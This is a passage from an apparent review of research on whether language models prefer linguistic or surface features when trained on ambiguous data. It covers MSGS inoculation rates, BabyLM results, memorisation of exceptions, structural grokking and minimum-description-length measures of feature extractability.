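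The wide intervals also make the size of the effect uncertain. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models change over in the same interval, so ten times as much pretraining may have made no difference, or it may have cut the number of sentences needed from nearly 100 to just over 30. From 100 million to 1 billion words, the number may have fallen from nearly 100 to just over 10, or only from just above 30 to just below 30. The direction of the effect is more certain, because in the individual tasks, too, models with more pretraining tend to have higher linguistic bias scores at the same inoculation rate.

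### Differences between feature pairs

The surface features differed greatly in how strongly they attracted the models, which the pooled results don't show. Sentence length attracted them least. Even with no inoculation, most models followed the linguistic feature over length, including models that followed the surface feature on most other tasks. Capitalisation attracted the models most strongly, and the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" fell in between.

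A model may ignore length because it has trouble measuring it. *More Room for Language* (2024), a study of how retrieving text during pretraining affects a model, includes 20 MSGS runs for every model and pair of features. It reports that length is generally the hardest surface feature for models to detect, while the irregular-verb feature is the easiest linguistic feature. When a model prefers a linguistic feature to length, the preference may therefore reflect the difficulty of detecting length rather than a linguistic bias, so the five surface features are not equally good tests of that bias.

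The models differed on the pair that contrasts irregular verbs with capitalisation. In its ambiguous data, sentences with an irregular past-tense verb are in title case, as in "The Cats Slept", and the others are in ordinary case, as in "The cats meow". The test sentences reverse the capitals, so "The cats slept" has label 1 and "The Cats Meow" has label 0. RoBERTa-base adopted the verb rule at an inoculation rate of 0.1%, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words adopted it reliably only at 1%.

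The models pretrained on 1 million words never adopted the verb rule, but with enough inoculation they stopped relying on capitalisation. The inoculating examples seem to have taught them that capitalisation was unreliable, but not to use the verb rule instead. Inoculation can therefore fail because a model keeps using capitalisation or because it stops without adopting the verb rule, so a model whose score rises from -1 to around 0 is not necessarily halfway to a linguistic rule.

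This pair also shows that the threshold inoculation rate depends on both the model and the pair of features. With all tasks pooled, the billion-word models switch by 0.3%, but here they need 1%. The likelier reason is a strong preference for capitalisation, since irregular verbs are not an especially difficult feature. Warstadt and colleagues caution that nine features fall far short of the full range of possible ones, and they draw no firm conclusions about which linguistic features RoBERTa favours.

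### Representing a feature before preferring it

From these results, Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent linguistic features from relatively little text but needs far more to learn to prefer them. They find that this preference emerges somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The first pretrained models to do well on language-understanding tasks, such as BERT, used a similar amount. They suggest that pretraining on less text may be of little use for most applications, which might explain why years passed between the first neural language models and the success of pretraining.

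The comparison between 100 million and 1 billion words supports the first part of this conclusion well. Models at both levels generally pass all the controls and have the same network size and sources of text, but the billion-word models need less inoculation. So something that affects the choice between features kept changing after the models could already learn each feature alone.

It is less clear whether the controls measure what the models learned in pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned every model on thousands of labelled sentences before testing it, so a model might have learned the feature then. An untrained network would have served as a baseline, but all 13 models in the main experiment had some pretraining. The design best rules out this explanation for irregular verbs, because the test verbs did not appear in fine-tuning and the model must already have had some information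 about them. The "-ing" verbs did appear in fine-tuning, so it could have contributed more to the main-verb results.

The controls also don't show how easily a model learns each feature. More pretraining might only make linguistic features easier to decode, without separately teaching the model which features matter. In that case too, the model would pass the controls early and change its preference late.

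The evidence for the proposed data threshold is much weaker. The interval from 1 billion to 30 billion words is wide, and MSGS does not measure how useful a model is. Warstadt and colleagues also acknowledge that models like RoBERTa-base still rely on surface patterns in ordinary inference and question-answering datasets, despite an overall linguistic bias on MSGS. They argue that those tasks need features that combine grammar, meaning and world knowledge, and that models probably need even more data to prefer such features.

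### What else differed between the models

RoBERTa-base provides the experiment's only evidence about pretraining on more than 1 billion words, but its training data was also more varied than the other models'. Its developers added news articles, web pages and a collection of stories to Wikipedia and books. The extra variety might matter as much as the extra words. Holding the sources constant would have been hard, since Wikipedia and the original book collection together came to only about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

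RoBERTa-base is also a single pretrained model, so its results do not show how a second network with the same pretraining would behave. BERT, which had about a tenth as much pretraining, offers some independent support because it strongly favoured a structural rule on some of Warstadt and Bowman's tasks. But those tasks mostly used a word's position as the competing feature, so they do not show how BERT would behave if the competing feature were capitalisation or the word "the".

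Differences in network size are a limited problem here. Although the search covered five sizes, the selected models at 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words all have 125 million parameters, the same as RoBERTa-base. Only the 1-million-word models are smaller, with 45 million parameters and half as many layers, which might partly explain their failure to change over. Their perplexity of over 130 suggests that lack of text was a problem regardless of network size.

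The amount of training is harder to separate from the amount of text. Multiplying the maximum number of steps by the batch size gives the most text samples each model could have processed, counting repeats. By this measure, the 100-million-word models trained about three times as long in total as the 10-million-word models, and the billion-word models about twice as long as the 100-million-word ones. Some runs may have stopped early, because the team ended a run when it stopped improving. The three models at each level also differ in these settings, so the variation among them doesn't come only from random starting weights.

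Two of the three models trained on a billion words each match a different 100-million-word model in size, maximum steps and batch size. In both pairs, the model trained on more text has the lower perplexity, at 3.93 against 4.99 and 4.25 against 4.61. Comparing the linguistic bias scores of just these four models would isolate the effect of the amount of text much better than the pooled results do.

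Discarding runs when a model scores below 0.7 on a control also changes the mix of tasks between pretraining scales. Each linguistic feature appears in five of the 20 tasks, so a model that fails on both adjectives and the control construction loses ten tasks. The models pretrained on 1 million and 10 million words did poorly on these two features, so their pooled results lean more heavily on irregular verbs and main verbs than those of the models pretrained on more data. Since results differ so much between pairs of features, some of the apparent effect of pretraining could come from this change in the mix of tasks. The plots for individual tasks avoid this problem and show the same overall trend.

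Dropping these runs is still reasonable, but it means that each level of pretraining gets a slightly different test.

### MSGS in the BabyLM competition

The 2023 BabyLM competition brought MSGS into much wider use. Its organisers revealed MSGS two weeks before the results deadline, so that entrants could not tailor their models to it, and gave it 20% of the total score. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* explains that they first tried testing models without fine-tuning, or with just a few examples in the prompt, but the results were often at chance level, so they settled on fine-tuning. They also removed every sentence containing a word that appeared fewer than two times in the competition's 10-million-word corpus, which left between about 6,800 and 9,200 training sentences per ambiguous task.

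The competition used no inoculation, so it tested which features models prefer when training data is fully ambiguous, but not the inoculation rates at which those preferences change. It covered three linguistic features (main verb, control construction and adjective) and two surface features (the presence of "the" and its order relative to "a"). It did not include length, the surface feature that had only a weak pull against the linguistic ones.

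Charpentier and Samuel evaluated five models pretrained on the 100-million-word corpus, with at least nine runs per task. Three were the organisers' baselines: a RoBERTa, a T5 (which reads a text and generates the missing parts) and an OPT (which predicts the next word). The other two were LTG-BERT, a BERT variant designed for small corpora, and ELC-BERT, the modification of LTG-BERT that won the competition. All five had negative averages on the six ambiguous tasks.

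The RoBERTa baseline averaged -0.66, which agrees with the surface bias that Warstadt and colleagues found at 100 million words. Their models were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, whereas more than half of the baseline's BabyLM corpus is transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% comes from sources for children. The surface bias at this scale therefore does not depend on training with Warstadt and colleagues' corpus.

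This baseline averaged -0.67 with 10 million words, and ten times as much text made little difference. OPT improved more, from -0.64 to -0.44. Samuel likewise found negative averages with both amounts of text for every model he tested, including LTG-BERT, which stayed at -0.43. These results fit the 2020 finding that models trained on either amount follow surface features without inoculation.

The rule about controls would have excluded many of these scores. The next table shows the average scores for the tasks that remain after applying the 0.7 cutoff to Charpentier and Samuel's average control scores for the 100-million-word models. This is only an approximation, because the original rule applies to each run separately.

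| Model | Average LBS, all six tasks | Controls averaging below 0.7 | Average LBS, remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | -0.26 | None | -0.26 (six tasks) |
| LTG-BERT | -0.42 | Adjective; order of "the" and "a" | -0.57 (two tasks) |
| OPT | -0.44 | Adjective; presence of "the" | -0.81 (two tasks) |
| T5 | -0.57 | Adjective | -0.67 (four tasks) |
| RoBERTa | -0.66 | Adjective | -0.67 (four tasks) |

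OPT changes the most. It scored only 0.14 on the control for the presence of "the", so its near-zero scores on two of the tasks with that feature are weak evidence that it is neutral. On the two tasks where it could learn both features, it had the strongest surface bias of the five.

The design of the network mattered about as much as the amount of text. Charpentier and Samuel trained three variants of ELC-BERT on the same 100 million words, changing only details of how each layer combines the outputs of earlier layers. The averages ranged from -0.38 to -0.13. Results varied widely between runs, so differences of this size may not be reliable. On the task with the main verb and the presence of "the", ELC-BERT averaged -0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so most runs were close to one extreme or the other.

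### Larger models and an apparent contradiction

Warstadt and colleagues expected even more pretraining to give a more consistent linguistic bias, since RoBERTa-base seemed to be only partway through the change. The BabyLM competition's reference models allow a rough check. The organisers fine-tuned both the public RoBERTa-base and Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports MSGS scores of 0.24 for RoBERTa-base and 0.26 for Llama 2, so much more pretraining and a much larger model brought almost no improvement. This counts against the idea that scale alone will produce a consistent linguistic bias, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two networks differ in design and Llama 2 predicts only the next word.

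RoBERTa-base's score of 0.24 is also surprising in itself, because the official average includes the five controls. If the model solved those perfectly, its average on the six ambiguous tasks was (11 × 0.24 - 5)/6, or about -0.39. That average would reach zero only if its control scores averaged as low as 0.53, and it had done well on the controls in 2020. So the same public model that showed a linguistic bias in 2020 probably showed a surface bias in 2023.

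The choice of tasks must be part of the reason, because the competition left out length, which models easily pass over in favour of linguistic features. But it cannot be the whole reason, because the competition also left out capitalisation, the surface feature that competes most strongly with linguistic ones, and kept the tasks with the presence of "the", on which RoBERTa-base had usually followed the linguistic feature. The filtered training sets and different fine-tuning settings may also have contributed. The linguistic bias of RoBERTa-base seems to depend on the tasks and settings, and is less secure than the surface bias of the models with little pretraining.

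One competition entry, Contextualizer, suggests the opposite. It was pretrained on 100 million words and scored 0.58. Even if its control scores were perfect, this implies an average of at least 0.23 on the ambiguous tasks, and so a linguistic bias with far less than a billion words of distinct text. Its developers recombined passages from different contexts 40 times, which produced as many training samples as a dataset of 4 billion words would. If the result is sound, repeated training on rearranged text can partly replace new text. But the official scores are not very reliable. ELC-BERT's official score was 0.47, while its developers' own control and ambiguous results average only 0.26 over the same 11 tasks.

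### Later use and re-runs

The organisers dropped MSGS the following year. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) lists two sets of grammatical sentence pairs, a group of language-understanding tasks and a new test of world knowledge for the text-only models. It describes the tasks as largely the same as before and does not explain the omission. MSGS is also missing from the official tasks for 2026, which *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists in full. The newer list has more tests that need no fine-tuning and includes comparisons with human reading times and with the ages at which children learn words.

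No repeat of the 2020 experiment with newly pretrained models at all five levels seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture* (2025), in which Loáiciga, Fysikoudi and Sayeed pretrained the 10-million-word version of ELC-BERT twelve more times with smaller batches and, in most cases, much less computation. They did not attempt a strict replication because they lacked the hardware for the original settings. They report an improvement on MSGS, with scores from 39 to 47, compared with 29.4 for the original.

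The higher MSGS scores are unlikely to reflect a stronger linguistic bias. The same models scored between 44% and 52% on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing gives 50% and the original scored 80%. The highest MSGS score came from a model with just 21 minutes of pretraining. Loáiciga and colleagues describe their scores as average accuracies, whereas the original 29.4 is an average correlation multiplied by 100. On an accuracy scale, 39 to 47 would be slightly worse than guessing. Six of the twelve models share just two MSGS scores, identical to two decimal places, which is easier to explain if they had learned very little than if each had learned its own way of classifying the sentences.

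## What an inoculation rate measures

An inoculation rate of 0.1% is ten sentences in MSGS and about 350 captions in Kuribayashi and Baldwin's experiment on subject-verb agreement. The rate is the share of the training set that separates the two rules. It doesn't show how many different examples do so or how often the model processes them, and both numbers help explain how a model can train on examples that contradict the surface rule and still follow that rule.

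### Rate, count and exposure

Lovering and colleagues used 2,000 training examples in their English experiments, so an inoculation rate of 0.1% means two sentences. Their experiments with number sequences used 200,000 examples, so the same rate means 200 sequences.

The studies also differ in how the examples enter the training set. Warstadt and colleagues substituted them for ambiguous examples, which keeps the size of the set fixed, while Kuribayashi and Baldwin added them to the existing set. The difference hardly matters at low rates, since an extra 1% makes up 0.99% of the enlarged set. At 50%, the highest rate Lovering and colleagues tried, the added examples would make up only a third of the enlarged set.

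The choice of which examples to count in the total can matter more. In one experiment, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* added 10,000 disambiguating examples to 100,000 existing ones, which gives a rate of 9%. But half of the original examples were statements that the network only had to repeat. If all the added examples were questions, the rate among questions was about 17%.

How often a model processes the examples depends on the length of training. An MSGS run makes five passes through 10,000 sentences in batches of 16 and updates the network's weights once per batch, for 625 updates per pass and 3,125 in all. Ten inoculating sentences, each processed five times, can appear in at most 50 of these updates, so at least 3,075 updates use only sentences that fit both rules. The table compares this with the two caption datasets, assuming random batches of 512.

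| Experiment, at a rate of 0.1% | Ambiguous examples | Disambiguating examples | Passes | Times the model processes one | Updates that include one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSGS | 9,990 | 10 | 5 | 50 | At most 50 of 3,125 |
| Natural captions | 348,861 | 349 | About 15 | About 5,100 | About 4,000 of 10,000 |
| Artificial captions | 15,000 | 15 | About 34 | About 510 | About 400 of 1,000 |

The last column exaggerates the difference, because an update averages over its batch. One sentence counts for 1/16 of an update in MSGS and 1/512 in the caption experiments. By this measure, the disambiguating examples have the weight of about three full updates in MSGS, ten with natural captions and one with artificial captions. This total is the rate multiplied by the number of updates. Two experiments with the same rate and number of updates therefore give their disambiguating examples the same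 total weight, whether there are ten examples or ten thousand, although more examples add variety.

The kind of example matters too. All of Lovering and colleagues' counterexamples have the surface feature without the linguistic one, so they are labeled 0. A model that answers 1 only when both features are present fits all of them, however many there are. MSGS also inoculates with sentences that have the linguistic feature without the surface one, and such a model gets about half of all its inoculating sentences wrong.

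### What ten examples would prove to an ideal reasoner

Ten sentences out of 10,000 may seem too few to matter, but a reasoner who had to choose between the two rules would find them decisive. The following calculation is an illustration, and nothing suggests that a network carries it out. Suppose that either the linguistic rule L or the surface rule S produced the labels, and that each label has a 1% chance of being wrong. The label of an ambiguous example is equally probable under both rules, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The label of an inoculating example has a probability of 0.99 under L and 0.01 under S. After k inoculating examples, Bayes' rule gives

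$$\frac{P(L \mid \text{data})}{P(S \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(L)}{P(S)} \times \left(\frac{0.99}{0.01}\right)^k = \frac{P(L)}{P(S)} \times 99^k$$

The last factor favours L by 9,801 to 1 after two examples and by about 10²⁰ to 1 after ten. In logarithms, each example adds ln 99, or about 4.6 nats (units of evidence on the natural-log scale), so ten add about 46. After ten examples, a reasoner who first thought S a billion times more likely than L would be practically certain of L.

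The ambiguous examples cancel out, so the result depends on the number of unambiguous examples, not their percentage. It also depends on the assumed share of wrong labels. Ten unambiguous examples would favour L by about 3.5 billion to 1 if 10% of labels were wrong, but by only about 58 to 1 if 40% were.

The reasoner could instead estimate the noise from the data. The best estimate is then ten wrong labels in 10,000 under S and none under L, and the evidence for L rises to 79 nats. For this reasoner, each exception is more informative when the rate is lower. Ten exceptions among 100,000 sentences would give 102 nats, because these ten labels are less likely to be mistakes if the rest of the data is cleaner.

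In MSGS, though, even the models pretrained on a billion words leaned towards the surface features at an inoculation rate of 0.1%. A prior preference alone could explain this only if it exceeded 10²⁰ to 1. More likely, the calculation leaves out other rules that a network can learn.

### The surface rule with memorised exceptions

One such rule is to follow the surface feature except on these ten sentences. It predicts every training label as well as L does, so the labels give no evidence for one over the other. On any new sentence it gives the same answer as S, so a model that learned it would fit its training data perfectly and still have a linguistic bias score of -1.

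The disadvantage of this rule is its length. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten sentences out of 10,000, so specifying the exceptions takes about 111 bits. Suppose the reasoner halves a rule's prior probability for every bit needed to state it. The surface rule with exceptions is then more probable than the linguistic rule only if the linguistic rule takes over 111 bits more to state than the plain surface rule. The same calculation gives 21 bits for two exceptions in 2,000 sentences and about 4,000 bits for the 349 natural captions. All three cases have a rate of about 0.1%, but memorising the exceptions takes far more bits in the largest dataset.

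*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* makes a related comparison with explicit grammars, scoring each on its simplicity and its fit to the data. One grammar was hierarchical, and another, called "flat", just listed every sentence pattern in the training data. With 12 patterns, the log scores were -203 for the hierarchical grammar and -311 for the flat one. With 120 patterns, they were -1,006 and -5,141, so the hierarchical grammar's lead grew almost fortyfold. A third grammar, which lets any type of word follow any other, scored best on the 12 patterns. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules after training on the 12 patterns, but generalised hierarchically after training on the 120. Both training sets had 50,000 sentences, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference. However, only the 120-pattern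 set included relative clauses, so the number of patterns may not be the only cause.

Networks learn by small adjustments that reduce their loss, which in classification is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Suppose a network has learned the surface rule and gives every surface answer with probability p. With the usual loss, each ambiguous sentence pushes the network's output towards more confidence with a strength of 1 - p, and each inoculating sentence pushes it the other way with a strength of p. For 9,990 ambiguous and ten inoculating sentences, the two balance when

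$$9{,}990\,(1-p) = 10\,p, \quad \text{so } p = 0.999$$

A network that cannot distinguish the ten sentences from the rest will settle at 99.9% confidence. Its average loss is then only about 0.008 nats per sentence, and it can reduce this further only by using something that sets the ten apart. That could be the linguistic feature or a peculiarity of each sentence, such as an unusual combination of words. So little loss remains that a short training run might end here, with the network still getting all ten wrong.

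### Evidence that networks memorise exceptions

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect in a small artificial task. Each example had a core feature that always matched the label and a spurious feature that matched it in 90% of the training data. They made the spurious feature stronger so that the model would learn it faster. With only these two features, the model learned the spurious one first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the remaining 10%. When each example also had its own random values, the model used them to memorise the exceptions instead of shifting, and it got new exceptions wrong. The paper also proves that a linear model, given enough random values and a strong enough spurious feature, fits all the training data but still follows the spurious feature on nearly every new example.

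Sentences resemble the second version of this task, because almost every sentence contains details that could identify it. The exceptions were also a hundred times more frequent than at the lowest MSGS rate, so a high rate does not by itself prevent memorisation. But a linear model of a few numerical features is very different from a pretrained language model.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) attributes the choice between rules to memorisation. When models are large enough to fit all their training data, training favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise. In MSGS the labels follow the linguistic rule exactly, so it should leave nothing to memorise, but a model with little pretraining may misjudge the linguistic feature in some sentences. If it misjudged 1% of the training sentences, the linguistic rule would leave 100 to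 memorise, while the surface rule would leave only ten at an inoculation rate of 0.1%. By this reasoning, a model should switch to the linguistic rule roughly when the inoculation rate exceeds its error rate on the linguistic feature.

The order of learning also favours the surface rule. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified model learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that learning a simpler spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature, and that the spurious feature persists even after the network has learned the core one.

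Evidence from larger networks is weaker. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied an image classifier trained to distinguish land birds from water birds, mostly shown against matching backgrounds. For birds on the wrong background, accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher on training images than on test images, compared with about one point or less for the rest. Disabling up to three of the network's channels (groups of units that detect one visual pattern) changed training accuracy on these exceptions by up to 12 points, but by only about 2 points on the other images. The paper concludes that a few channels memorise the exceptions. However, even in training, the network classified only 48% of the land birds on water correctly, so it had not learned many of the exceptions.

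Qin and colleagues kept the share of repeated statements that favoured the hierarchical rule at 1% (500 of 50,000) and varied how many different structures those 500 had. With only a few structures, the networks memorised them without committing to a general rule. With many, the networks settled on the linear rule. The 500 statements were indirect evidence, since none was a question that separates the rules. Inoculating examples might have had a stronger effect.

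For MSGS, comparing a model's accuracy on the inoculating sentences used in training with its accuracy on held-out ones from the same templates would show whether memorisation is the reason for low scores. Warstadt and colleagues plotted the held-out results. A model that gets the ten training sentences right and the held-out ones wrong has memorised exceptions. If it gets both wrong, it has not learned from the inoculation, and longer training might help. If it gets both right but fails on the test templates, it has learned something that works only in the training templates.

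### Injection rates in the caption experiments

Kuribayashi and Baldwin varied the inoculation rate, which they call the injection rate, and tracked the model's preference throughout training. They tested rates of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1%. The caption "two yellow circles with three blue hexagons take a photo" is ambiguous because the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both plural. In "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer", only the subject is plural, so the verb form supports the hierarchical rule. At test, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the caption with "play" and with "plays".

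The natural captions came from a large collection of images and descriptions on the web. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, sorted them into ambiguous and disambiguating captions, and may have misclassified some. Another program wrote the artificial captions from a template and drew matching pictures of coloured shapes. The part of the model that produced text had 124 million parameters and started with random weights, so it had to learn English from the captions.

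At a low injection rate, models trained on either kind of caption first moved towards the linear rule, scoring below the chance level of 50. From about 0.5%, they gradually acquired the hierarchical rule. That rate corresponds to about 1,744 natural captions but only 75 artificial ones. If the number of injected captions decided the outcome, the natural captions should have needed a much lower rate. But the experiment tested only three rates above zero, which is too few to rule out such a difference, because the change could begin anywhere between 0.1% and 0.5% in either dataset.

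The next table gives the scores at 1% for the main model, which used a standard pretrained image encoder, and for a version that received random noise instead of images.

| Captions | Updates | Times the model had processed a disambiguating caption | Score with images | Score without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1,000 | About 5,100 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Natural | 5,000 | About 25,000 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
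| Natural | 10,000 | About 51,000 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| Artificial | 100 | About 510 | 90.6 | 33.2 |
| Artificial | 500 | About 2,500 | 99.7 | 100 |

After 1,000 updates on natural captions, the model had had about ten times as many exposures to disambiguating examples as an MSGS model has at the same inoculation rate, but its score was still close to chance. The model trained on artificial captions scored over 90 after a tenth as many exposures. When the data differ this much, the number of exposures therefore predicts the outcome no better than the rate does. The artificial captions all follow one template with a few dozen words, while a model trained on natural captions must learn far more English before either agreement rule is of much use.

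The score of 33.2 may not show a linear preference, because a model that always chooses the same verb form also gets a macro-F1 of about 33. Several other image-free models had almost the same score at this point. Some of the early linear preference in the artificial setting may therefore come from models that had not yet learned to vary the verb.

The gradual improvement is also an average over two seeds and many test sentences, so changes in single runs may have been more abrupt. The injection rate covers only the captions, so it leaves out any disambiguating sentences in a model's pretraining text. When Kuribayashi and Baldwin used a pretrained GPT-2, whose pretraining text contained many such sentences, as the text model, it scored 95.6 after 1,000 updates on natural captions.

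### Longer training can change the rule

The natural-caption models were still improving when training ended, so a longer run might have lowered the threshold rate. In question formation, longer training can reverse a preference without any disambiguating examples. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on the ambiguous question and tense tasks for 300,000 updates. Accuracy on new ambiguous sentences levelled off early, and earlier researchers had stopped training at that point. Murty and colleagues kept training, and average accuracy on disambiguating examples rose from under 40% to nearly 90% for questions and from under 50% to nearly 80% for the tense task. They call this structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training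 data.

The training loss on question formation had flattened after about 10,000 updates, so neither the loss nor the accuracy on ambiguous sentences would have predicted the later change. Most seeds eventually generalised hierarchically at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did.

An MSGS run processes 50,000 sentences in total, whereas these networks processed 2.4 million. Longer fine-tuning did not help in Warstadt and colleagues' pilot runs, but those runs could easily have ended before a change this late would appear.

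*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* provides a further reason to doubt that the result carries over to MSGS. It compared five training objectives and found that only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word of the input and output, consistently led to hierarchical generalisation. Networks trained only to classify sentences by which auxiliary should begin the corresponding question did not generalise hierarchically, even after 300,000 updates. MSGS also trains models to classify sentences, but its models, unlike these networks, are pretrained.

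The same paper shows that a network can contain both rules at once. One network answered 30% of disambiguating questions hierarchically. Switching off some of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, left a subnetwork that always followed the hierarchical rule. Switching off a different set left one that always followed the linear rule and still answered every ambiguous question correctly. Both subnetworks persisted through most of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither rule in untrained networks, so selecting heads does not by itself create the rules.

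With 10,000 disambiguating examples added, the full network generalised perfectly after a few thousand updates, and a search over 128 settings failed to find a linear subnetwork. Enough disambiguating data seems to stop the linear rule from forming, so it does not compete with the hierarchical rule. However, the 9% rate here is far above those in MSGS, so the experiment does not show whether a linear subnetwork would remain at 0.1% or 1%.

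Qin and colleagues attribute the late change to competition within the training data. The networks learned a rule directly when the repeated sentences favoured only that rule, but long delays became possible when the data mixed sentences favouring different rules. An inoculated training set is also a mixture, so training on it may be prone to the same delays.

### What to report besides the percentage

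A study should report the number of distinct disambiguating examples, the size of the training set, and whether the examples replaced others or were added to them. It should also describe how varied the examples are and which kinds of disagreement they include. Readers can calculate exposure if the study also gives the batch size and number of updates. Scores at several points in training show whether the preference had settled, and comparing accuracy on the disambiguating examples with accuracy on held-out examples of the same type can reveal whether the model memorised exceptions.

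To separate the effects of these quantities, experiments need to change one at a time. An experimenter could keep ten inoculating sentences and vary the number of ambiguous ones, with the number of updates fixed, to see whether the rate matters when the count stays the same. Another experiment could compare ten inoculating sentences that the model trains on five times each with 50 different ones that it trains on once each, keeping the training on ambiguous sentences the same. The total weight would be equal, but 50 sentences would be harder to memorise, so a higher linguistic bias score with 50 would suggest that memorising the ten exceptions had let the model keep the surface rule.

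## Why some feature pairs need more disambiguating examples

In the MSGS experiments, most models ignored sentence length without any inoculation but needed a lot of it to stop relying on capitalisation. One explanation is that some features are easier for a model to extract. A feature's extractability is how easily a classifier can decode it from the model's representations, the lists of numbers that the model turns sentences into. If "the" is much easier to extract than the form of the main verb, a model trained on ambiguous data may learn to predict all the labels from "the" before it uses the verb at all.

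### Measuring extractability in bits

Researchers often look for a feature with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from a model's representations. The probe's accuracy can be misleading. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the representations of ELMo, an early pretrained language model. Some probes predicted each word's part of speech, and others predicted randomly assigned tags. On one layer, the probes scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. On another, they did better on the random tags than on the real ones. The random tags played no part in ELMo's training, so the probes must have learned each word's tag themselves.

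Voita and Titov therefore measured the minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. They imagine a sender, Alice, who has the labels, and a receiver, Bob, who doesn't. One way to calculate the length is the online code:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a classifier, its starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the data into blocks that get larger.
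2. Alice sends the first block of labels without using a classifier. If there are K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no feature.
3. Alice and Bob each train the classifier on all the labels sent so far. They start from the same weights and use the same data, so they end up with identical classifiers.
4. Alice uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which it gives probability p costs -log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin flip costs one bit.
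5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

Let t₁ be the number of labels in the first block, tᵢ the number sent by the end of block i, S the number of blocks, and pᵢ the predictions of the classifier trained on the first i blocks. The total is then

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j)$$

The researcher trains the classifier on larger and larger parts of the data and adds up its losses on the block that follows each part, without sending anything. Here is an invented example with 800 yes-or-no labels, in which the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

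| Labels in block | Easy feature: probability of correct label | Bits | Hard feature: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No classifier yet | 100 | No classifier yet | 100 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Total: 800 | | 124 | | 309 |

Both classifiers end up equally accurate, but the hard feature has a longer description because the classifier needed more examples to learn it. Similarly, on the ELMo layer where accuracy differed by less than six points, the description was 515,000 bits long for the arbitrary tags and 96,000 for the real ones.

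Lovering and colleagues used the online code to compare two features, but they trained the whole language model at each step instead of a probe on fixed representations. Their figures are therefore closer to a measure of how quickly a model learns a feature when fine-tuned on it alone. They calculated relative extractability by dividing the surface feature's description length by that of the target feature, which determines the label. A value above 1 means the target feature is the easier of the two. In the invented example, if the surface feature is the easy one, the value is 124/309, or 0.40.

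### Predicting the threshold rate

Lovering and colleagues expected models to need fewer disambiguating examples when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, using a small LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time. The surface feature, which took about 400 bits to describe, was always whether the sequence contained the number 2. They tried four target features.

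| Target feature | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains the number 1 | 0.3 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 176 |
| Two adjacent numbers are the same | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 398 |

Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits. For two of these features, sending them with the classifier took more bits than that. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifier overfitted the small early blocks.

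They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the ambiguous training data with disambiguating sequences. When the target was "contains the number 1", the network made no test errors after 0.1% of the data was replaced. When the target was "first equals last", it still failed after a large share was replaced. This fits the hypothesis, but the three harder features all have a relative extractability of about 0.001 or 0.002, so the experiment mainly compares one easy target with three extremely hard ones.

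Lovering and colleagues' experiments with English covered the middle of the range much better. They built 20 datasets in which a model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Seven were about subject-verb agreement, four were about words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and nine were about sentences with a missing object, like "I know what you recognized". In one dataset, the grammatical training sentences all contained a negation word, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". A disambiguating example was "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", which contains "not" but is ungrammatical because "not" is in the wrong place to allow "ever".

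Each dataset began with 2,000 ambiguous sentences, and the team added disambiguating ones at rates of 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The threshold rate was the lowest rate at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. The next table gives the rank correlation between the threshold rate and three measures of description length across the 20 datasets. The last model in the table is an LSTM that starts from GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors.

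| Model | Relative extractability | Length of surface feature alone | Length of target feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | -0.82 | -0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | -0.74 | -0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | -0.67 | -0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with GloVe | -0.58 | -0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | -0.50 | -0.45 | -0.08 |

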